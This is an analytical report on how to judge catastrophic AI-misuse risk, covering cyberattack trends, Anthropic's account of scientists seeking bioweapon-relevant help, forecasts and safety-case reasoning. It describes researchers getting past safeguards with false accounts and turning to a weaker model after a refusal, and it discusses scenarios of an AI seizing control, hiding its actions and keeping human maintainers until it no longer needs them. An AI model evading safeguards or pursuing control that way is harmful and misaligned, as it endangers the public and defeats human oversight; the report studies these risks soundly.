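Finally, the rise is only about three months old. By the rule of three, three months without a catastrophe rule out only an average rate above about one a month. Nobody feared a rate that high, so the lack of a catastrophe that autumn is almost no evidence about the risk.

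If motive is the main reason, the record is weak evidence about whether a catastrophic cyberattack is hard, because hardly anyone has tried one. The evidence on difficulty is also changing. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* discussed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Attackers who relied on old weaknesses in the autumn may therefore soon not need them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

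### Five cases in biology

The public record of AI misuse in biology is much smaller. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report describing five cases, summarised in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Three concerned changes to viruses that might make them more dangerous, and two concerned toxins. Two of the virus cases were applications for research funding, and one of the toxin projects was presented as a search for new medicines.

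Anthropic knew what the researchers had asked for and something about who they were. One group had ties to a military research institute, and a scientist outside that group worked in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Some had used false accounts or intermediaries to get access. When Claude refused to help the military-linked group, the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered.

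The company could not establish what the research was for. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from these cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. The diseases involved already threaten public health, so scientists have good reason to study them, and armies fund research to protect their own troops. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of a secret programme, but a scientist may also do it to use the best available tool in a country where it isn't available. Koblentz says an investigator would need to look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

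A chatbot company also can't tell from a request for help with an experiment whether anyone carried the experiment out. Even a successful grant application might have succeeded without Claude.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research projects. It judged most of them to be ordinary civilian science but said some could have had other uses. The total gives the five cases some context, but we can't calculate a rate of misuse from it because Anthropic didn't say how many of the projects worried it.

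All five cases involved working scientists, so they have little bearing on whether AI would turn a novice into a threat. They fit the view of many biosecurity experts that skilled people with AI are the greater concern. They also don't show a surge like the one in computer crime. But if biology is slow, any harm there would appear later, so the lack of a surge so far can't show whether such harm is nearly impossible or only delayed.

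### Defenders have AI too

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for software flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and software attacks to study which side benefits when both invest more. In both cases, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A stripped-down example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, which has a probability of q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

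1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰.

The attacker does best when both sides search for vulnerabilities moderately well. If both search badly, the attacker rarely finds any, and if both search well, the attacker finds nearly all of them but the defender has found them too.

That calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a fraction f of those flaws on a particular computer, the attacker's chance for each flaw becomes q(1 − fq). The last column of the table uses f = 0.9.

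| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance if defenders fix every flaw they find | If they fix nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

Better AI eventually makes the program safe if every flaw the defender finds is repaired. If one in ten goes unrepaired, the attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of success, even when both sides find every flaw. The attacks that the NCSC described in November mostly exploited weaknesses whose remedies were known but had not been applied.

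AI is helping defenders find flaws. Horne said that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. This suggests that q is rising, but it doesn't show whether q has passed the point where further increases favour defence. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the undergrowth. His comparison is close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, but their result gives no date for the turning point, and organisations keep writing new software with new flaws. Formal verification can rule out some kinds of flaw in advance, but only in programs that somebody has verified.

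Attackers and defenders also can't use AI in the same way, as the NCSC points out in *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network. But a hospital's defensive agent could shut down the wrong machine and cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent, so people have to check its decisions, which takes time. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defence is not yet reliable enough.

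Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that defences against misuse should mainly lie outside the model. The harm from a persuasive email depends on whether it is used for marketing or for fraud, and the model that writes it doesn't have that information. Training the model to refuse such requests will therefore block some honest users and let some criminals through. Email filters, browser warnings and operating system protections work where the attack happens, whichever model the criminal used. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

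The events of 2026 support much of this. Refusals by one company's model don't stop people who use cheap open models, and the group that Claude turned away tried another model. But Anthropic noticed that group because it was monitoring its own service, and it couldn't have monitored an open model running on a private computer. An AI company's safeguards can give warning even when they don't stop the project. Defences outside the model also have to be maintained, and the victims in Britain were largely organisations that had not maintained theirs. Developers of email filters have had decades of small failures to learn from, but nobody can safely develop a defence against catastrophe that way.

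Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that giving everyone AI would not restore the balance in every field. They expect attackers to keep an advantage when they target critical infrastructure, where operators are slow to install fixes because some systems have to run without interruption and some suppliers no longer exist. In the example above, if operators fix only half of the flaws they find, the attacker's chance of finding a way in stays at 99.9 per cent even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws. The example leaves out safeguards that software can't override. Critical infrastructure often has them, so an attacker who gets into the computers can't necessarily cause mass harm.

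Hendrycks and colleagues also expect attackers to keep the advantage in biology. Software companies can patch millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine needs testing, manufacture and distribution, and a disease can spread during all three. AI may shorten the design stage, but defenders still face the experimental bottleneck. They can avoid some of the delay by funding measures such as better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment before an outbreak begins. These work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet.

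## Scenario studies and expert forecasts

The records of AI misuse contain no catastrophe, and nobody can run a trial of one, so researchers have to study hypothetical ones. Some work out what specific scenarios would require, while others ask experts how likely a catastrophe is.

### RAND tests an argument for calm

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

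The RAND researchers examined three areas and reached a different verdict on each. For nuclear war, they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer adds that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

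The team couldn't determine whether pathogens were likely to cause human extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction they identified is that some communities would isolate themselves during a pandemic that threatened the species.

The third area was geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale. The team found "a true extinction threat" here that might refute their hypothesis, since someone could in principle make the planet too hot to live on. But they thought it was unclear how AI would help cause this.

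Vermeer concludes that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to cause, though it is not absurd to say that AI could do it. An AI would need the goal of extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and a way to keep running once those people were dead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI researchers caused a stir in September 2026 by publicly acknowledging a non-zero chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade. RAND's findings are compatible with that statement, since "non-zero" could mean one in ten or one in a billion.

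The word "conclusively" made the hypothesis easier to defend, because a scenario that the team couldn't rule out, such as the one about disease, does not refute it. An argument for calm depends on the stronger claim that extinction is very unlikely, and the study gives no probability of extinction.

The report also says that extinction would be plausible only if somebody were "intentionally seeking that outcome". This is reassuring about accidents but offers little comfort about misuse, which is deliberate.

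### 800,000 survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent of humanity, so an event could kill more than eight billion people without causing extinction.

Causing a catastrophe requires far less than causing extinction. Remote communities might save the species by isolating themselves, but this would not prevent mass deaths elsewhere. The requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers also does not apply to a catastrophe that leaves billions of people alive.

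This is why two RAND publications from the same year can be compatible even though they sound contradictory. Brent and McKelvey conclude that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Even if they are right, such a weapon could kill very many people and still fall far short of killing everyone.

Even if a few thousand people survived, the species might still die out. The extinction report acknowledges that a small group of survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that someone might combine several methods. Both points weaken the reassurance about extinction, though there is reason to worry about catastrophe even without them.

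### Would an AI have to hurry?

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects to the study, arguing that an AI, or a team led by one, could take control first and kill people later, by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom have to kill everyone who might resist. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or one in 8,000.

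A commenter replied that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. The commenter also wanted a concrete example of how an AI would do it, and didn't see how loss of control would make nuclear weapons more capable of wiping people out. The response was that whoever rules a population can do what they like with it, that past genocides needed only simple technology, and that an AI with permanent control could wait as long as it liked.

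The response succeeds against some of RAND's obstacles. Isolated communities are much safer from a two-year pandemic than from a hostile ruler who can search for them for centuries. An AI with plenty of time could also keep its human maintainers until it no longer needed them. But the argument then depends on how hard it is to gain control, and Rotterdam is a poor measure of that. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities, and the 1,150 deaths don't measure the effort it took to build that army.

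For misuse, the objection matters most if a group used AI to seize power, because someone who only wanted to kill very many people would not need to rule them first.

The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields. Every scenario study has this problem, because researchers can examine only the dangers they think of. So although one convincing scenario is enough to show that a danger exists, failed scenarios can't rule danger out, however many are tried. Scenarios can also exaggerate danger, since a detailed story often seems more likely than it is.

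### Putting numbers on the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports what was then the largest study of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.

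The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. The institute then asked how that estimate would change if AI reached various levels of ability. For AI that matched the best team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose fivefold, to 1.5 per cent. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

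The experts also considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to do a demanding piece of laboratory work with viruses. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent in that case, or 0.4 per cent with two safeguards in place. Developers would keep the best models private and make them hard to trick into giving forbidden answers, and the law would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Both are maintained barriers, so the lower forecast applies only while they last.

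GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement in a simple model. If AI gives certain laboratory skills to a further 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates and helps them plan an attack, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises in the model from 0.15 to 1 per cent. GovAI equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The annual figure is therefore an average over many years with no deaths from this cause and a few with an enormous number.

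A crowd forecast from late 2025 in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030 at 7 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent a year over four years. This question is wider because it also covers outbreaks among animals and plants, and doesn't require anyone to die.

| Forecast | Event | Assumption about AI | Chance per year |
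|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | None specified | 0.3% |
| Same | Same | Matches top virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| Same | Same | Enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory work | 1.25% |
| Same | Same | Same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |
| GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | No added help | 0.15% |
| Same | Same | Gives more graduates the skills and helps them plan | 1.0% |
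| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Major engineered outbreak among people, animals or plants | None specified | About 1.8% |

An annual risk of 1.5 per cent would amount to a 14 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years, compared with 3 per cent at the baseline. These forecasts concern much smaller events than the extinction that RAND studied. A disease could kill 100,000 people and leave 99.999 per cent of humanity alive.

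### Too slow and too fast

Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained another of the listed abilities, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

When the institute surveyed a new group of 77 people after August 2025, their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, although the first group's conditional forecast, taken literally, implies that the annual risk is now 1.5 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the new group consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their question was slightly broader because it included outbreaks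 that did a trillion dollars of damage, which should, if anything, have made their forecasts a little higher. They may not have known how well AI had done on the test, may have decided that it mattered less than the first group supposed, or may simply have had different opinions. Whatever the reason, their forecast makes the fivefold increase look less dependable.

Participants in the second survey also erred in the opposite direction. Their median prediction for novices with AI in Active Site's laboratory trial was about five times the actual rate of 5 per cent. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, while the superforecasters predicted 16 per cent. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

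Some experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a difficult test, and others expected it to help beginners much more than it did. These errors concern different parts of the problem, so one doesn't offset the other. Someone who corrects only the first will probably overestimate the present danger, while correcting only the second may leave them surprised by how quickly the danger grows.

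Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would have to find to change their minds. If 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. But the forecasters predicted that only 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

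### Can anyone mark the forecasts?

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against hundreds of outcomes a year, but epidemic forecasters get almost no chances to do so. Years without an epidemic provide little evidence about the annual risk, just as years without a mass attack provide little evidence about the risk of attacks. Ten years without an epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.3 per cent over one of 1.5 per cent by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 250 such years to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

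An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, which is informative but far from decisive. People might also disagree about whether it counted, just as scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Parry and colleagues' question includes accidental leaks as well as attacks, so their figures are not estimates of misuse alone.

A median can also hide how much forecasters disagree. In the second group's first survey, a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005 per cent and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference. Averaging 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent gives a risk of about 0.44 per cent, well above the median, because the high forecast raises the average much more than the low one lowers it.

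The range was much narrower in the repeat survey. This could mean that everyone had learned from the same good evidence, or that people had moved towards the group. The trial was one piece of evidence about beginners in a laboratory, so it couldn't settle how many people want to cause an epidemic or whether the police would stop them.

Questions that have answers within a year or two offer a partial check on forecasters' accuracy. The 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent, and later at 0.1 per cent, both below the group's median. Their accuracy is a reason to give the lower figures some extra weight, but skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not extend to predicting terrorism.

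Secrecy makes forecasting harder. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the institute left the most sensitive biological questions out of the main event of its 2022 forecasting tournament and asked them only in a separate survey, because the organisers feared that discussion would spread dangerous information. This was sensible, but it meant that participants could not debate those questions as they did the others.

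Because experts are also scarce, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered using AI models to imitate them. Some were encouraged by studies in which simulated experts gave estimates close to those of real ones, while others worried that nobody had properly validated the method. For rare catastrophes, agreement with human experts is limited evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows how accurate the humans are.

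### What governments have been told

Official assessments emphasize probabilities less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts for governments, describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases biological and chemical risks. AI can give detailed and relevant help, but some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. The review finds it unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. It also reports that experts disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly cause human extinction.

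In June 2026, Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness (CBB) published a national threat assessment, the first since 2020. According to Sørensen's summary in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (2026), CBB thinks AI gives people without professional training only a limited advantage, because someone who already knows the subject has to check its answers. CBB considers the advantage significant for competent people, above all in developing new weapons. It concludes that the risk depends increasingly on intention and less on technical limits or access.

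That conclusion weakens arguments based on inherent barriers, at least for trained people, and makes the case for calm depend more on motive and policing. CBB's view of beginners is more reassuring than Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5.1 three months later, but the two may concern different groups, since Anthropic had in mind someone with a basic technical background.

The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) also found significant uncertainties. Its *AI and biotechnology* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring and discusses other precautions that don't require settling on a probability first, including compulsory checks on orders for synthetic genes and access controls for the most powerful biological AI models.

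Agreement among such bodies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have few studies to draw on. Sørensen reports that CBB cites two, from 2023 and 2024, whose findings conflict. The international review's main example of substantial help from AI is Anthropic's very small 2025 trial. The review adds that laws and treaties restrict experiments on weapons development and that much of the relevant data is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether governments have better evidence than the public.

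## What a rigorous argument would have to contain

Physicists have more than once had to show that an experiment would not destroy the world. Their arguments are among the most careful anyone has made about catastrophe, so they are a useful standard for arguments about AI misuse.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether its heat might start a nuclear chain reaction in the atmosphere. If colliding nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the planet. Three of the scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction released it at any temperature.

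Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three scientists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch. The margin of safety shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated enough air to those temperatures. Even then, a second physical effect would have drained energy from the reaction.

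They still could not quite exclude some more complicated kind of burning. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination, so a catastrophe remained possible even if the atmosphere could not burn. The report ends by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

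### Evidence from cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might produce a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined these fears and concluded that well-established physical laws firmly rule out both outcomes.

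They also had evidence that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest. Physicists noticed this difference themselves and looked for natural collisions without it. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* considers strangelets made by collisions in open space. Magnetic fields would slow these strangelets down, and newly forming stars would absorb them.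 If they were dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars. This reasoning put the risk below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Both groups were open about how they could be wrong. The review points out where the known laws of physics would have to fail for its conclusion to be false. The strangelet paper concedes that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to escape the argument, and it claims safety only "beyond reasonable doubt".

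The LHC review had a different kind of weakness. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, which runs the collider, so they were assessing their employer's machine.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

If a careful report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, should its readers use that number? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that they shouldn't, because the number holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

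P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this risk comes from the possible flaw. If the report's own estimate fell to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

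A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make serious mistakes in the hard sciences, even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a test explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reaction that supplied most of the energy.

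The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw too. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, survivors would see a perfect safety record, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed the flaw. The same problem affects arguments from humanity's long survival, though it matters less for smaller catastrophes, which would leave plenty of people to record them.

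Very small probability estimates therefore deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC review, spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The physics may well imply that number, but nobody can be nearly that sure of having made no mistake.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, both fail only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the LHC that has three such layers:

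- Several theories imply that any tiny black hole would vanish almost at once.
- If black holes did last, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, and the Earth would already have suffered the damage.
- If they lasted and had no charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

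Ord and colleagues still thought CERN should not treat the safety report as conclusive. Suppose the public would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below about 0.15 per cent. They saw no good grounds for a figure that low, though they had no evidence that the true figure was higher.

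One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The forecasts for a human-caused epidemic, at a few tenths of a per cent a year, aren't tiny either.

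### Why misuse is harder to bound

Attackers deliberately look for exceptions, so they may find a gap that random events such as cosmic-ray collisions would almost never expose. A collider review also covers one machine with a known design, whereas a general claim about misuse has to cover every method anyone might use, including those nobody has thought of yet. And the collider review relies on laws of physics that will be the same in ten years, while a claim about misuse depends on equipment, prices, regulations and AI models that will have changed by then.

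No natural record can fill the gap either. The closest equivalent to the cosmic-ray record is humanity's survival of natural diseases, but nobody designed those diseases or aimed them at people.

These differences make a flaw more likely, because an argument about misuse depends on assumptions about people and institutions as well as nature. They also make a flaw more dangerous, because somebody may be trying to do exactly what the argument wrongly ruled out. A mistake in the safety case for the LHC, by contrast, would be no particular reason to think that collisions destroy planets. Suppose an argument about misuse has a one in a hundred chance of containing a flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in ten. The total risk is then at least one in a thousand, however low the argument's own estimate.

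### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a standard form called a safety case. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and revise it until they retire the system.

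*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might write a safety case for an advanced AI model. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe enough because it isn't capable of causing serious harm even if it tries. The paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer first describes ways the model could contribute to serious harm. For each one, it chooses a test task that stands in for the real activity, decides how to run the test, and then shows that the model performs too poorly to be dangerous. This layout is useful because a critic can challenge each step separately, for example by arguing that the list of harms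 is incomplete or that the tests fail to bring out everything the model can do.

An inability argument relies on the AI being weak, whereas a reassurance argument is meant to hold even if the AI is brilliant. Inability arguments therefore stop working as models improve. By December 2026, two models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the same British institute had built, so their developers could no longer cite failure at that exercise as evidence of safety.

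Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows a similar change in biology. The company still makes an inability argument about new kinds of weapon, but not about known ones. For known weapons, the case for safety depends on safeguards that the company has to maintain.

### What to require of a reassurance argument

Anyone who argues that a catastrophic act will stay unlikely, however capable AI becomes, should do at least the following:

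- Name the actor, the harm and the period. "No lone graduate will cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people before 2030" is specific enough for evidence to count for or against it.
- State which barrier stops the most capable actor of that kind, and why better advice can't take its place.
- Separate inherent barriers from maintained ones. For each maintained barrier, say who maintains it and how much the risk would rise if they stopped.
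- Put a limit on the number of attempts, since even a very small chance of success adds up over many of them.
- Name an observation that would refute the claim.
- Estimate the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if it is.

The estimate for breaking RSA encryption meets most of these requirements, but arguments about physical harm usually meet only a few. In its extinction study, for example, RAND defined the harm exactly but gave no probability. Luuk's model has clearly stated assumptions but no measured test times.

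An observation that would refute the argument is the hardest part to supply, because the obvious one is the catastrophe itself. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a method also predicts smaller, more common events, which people can count. Laboratory results can also test the argument. The forecasters who followed the Active Site trial said in advance how far certain results from a future trial would raise their estimate of the risk. Someone who argues that tacit knowledge is a barrier could likewise name a success rate among novices that would refute the claim.

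### A barrier that depends on law

Anyone whose argument relies on a barrier has to say who maintains it, as the screening of DNA orders shows. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice in the mid-2000s. Governments have since begun to require it, but slowly and unevenly.

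| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal funding for life sciences |
| California | Law signed on 30 September 2026 | Companies that make or sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, in the state |
| European Union | Regulation proposed in December 2025 and still under discussion in June 2026 | Would cover certain high-risk products and synthesis machines |
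| United Kingdom | Ministers considering legislation in August 2026 | Undecided |

The American rules have changed repeatedly. The government published a screening framework in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether they had. The replacement came 15 months after the deadline, according to an analysis by the security non-profit NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

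The new policy is stricter than the old one. Suppliers used to mainly vouch for themselves, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, but the national standards institute, NIST, will now verify the screening. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. However, a future administration can revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on continued funding from Congress. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier, and both chambers are considering bills.

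California's law applies regardless of who funds the buyer, and violations can cost up to $5,000 a day. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) requires companies to follow the September 2024 federal framework and excludes any later version unless the state legislature adopts it. The federal government replaced that framework five weeks after the governor signed the law.

Elsewhere the rules are less settled. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes the European proposal. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that British ministers are considering new legislation on biological weapons or an amendment to existing law.

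Support for a legal duty to screen DNA synthesis orders is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter supporting one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers also have a commercial reason to support it, since a firm that screens carefully has to compete with firms that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

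An argument for calm that relies on screening needs a date, a place and an estimate of what would happen without screening. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that if AI spread laboratory skill widely, losing both screening and the protection of AI models would roughly triple the annual risk of a deadly epidemic.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

John Mueller's argument about nuclear terrorism is one of the most explicit reassurance arguments in print. He specifies the actor, a terrorist group, and the harm, a nuclear explosion. He gives a probability for each attempt, not for a period of time, but he also discusses how many attempts to expect. At his lower figure of 1 in 3.5 billion per attempt, the dozen attempts he can imagine would together have about a 1 in 290 million chance of producing an explosion.

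The argument is weaker on barriers. Some of Mueller's twenty barriers depend on policy, but his calculation gives them all the same odds, so it doesn't show how much safety would remain if policy weakened. He was also writing in 2010 and had no reason to ask which barriers a brilliant adviser could lower. Control of fissile material is the strongest candidate for a barrier that advice can't overcome, and an argument built on it alone would be easier to check than one built on all twenty.

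Investigators could test his figures before any explosion. If a group has an even chance at each barrier, its chance of passing the first ten is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of a dozen such groups gets that far is about 1 per cent. Finding a group that had failed only after passing ten barriers would therefore be good reason to doubt his odds.

The largest omission is the chance that the whole approach is mistaken. Suppose that Mueller has a nine in ten chance of being right, and that otherwise Matthew Bunn's estimate of 5.6 per cent per attempt is correct. The chance of at least one success in a dozen attempts is then

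0.1 × (1 − 0.944¹²) ≈ 0.05,

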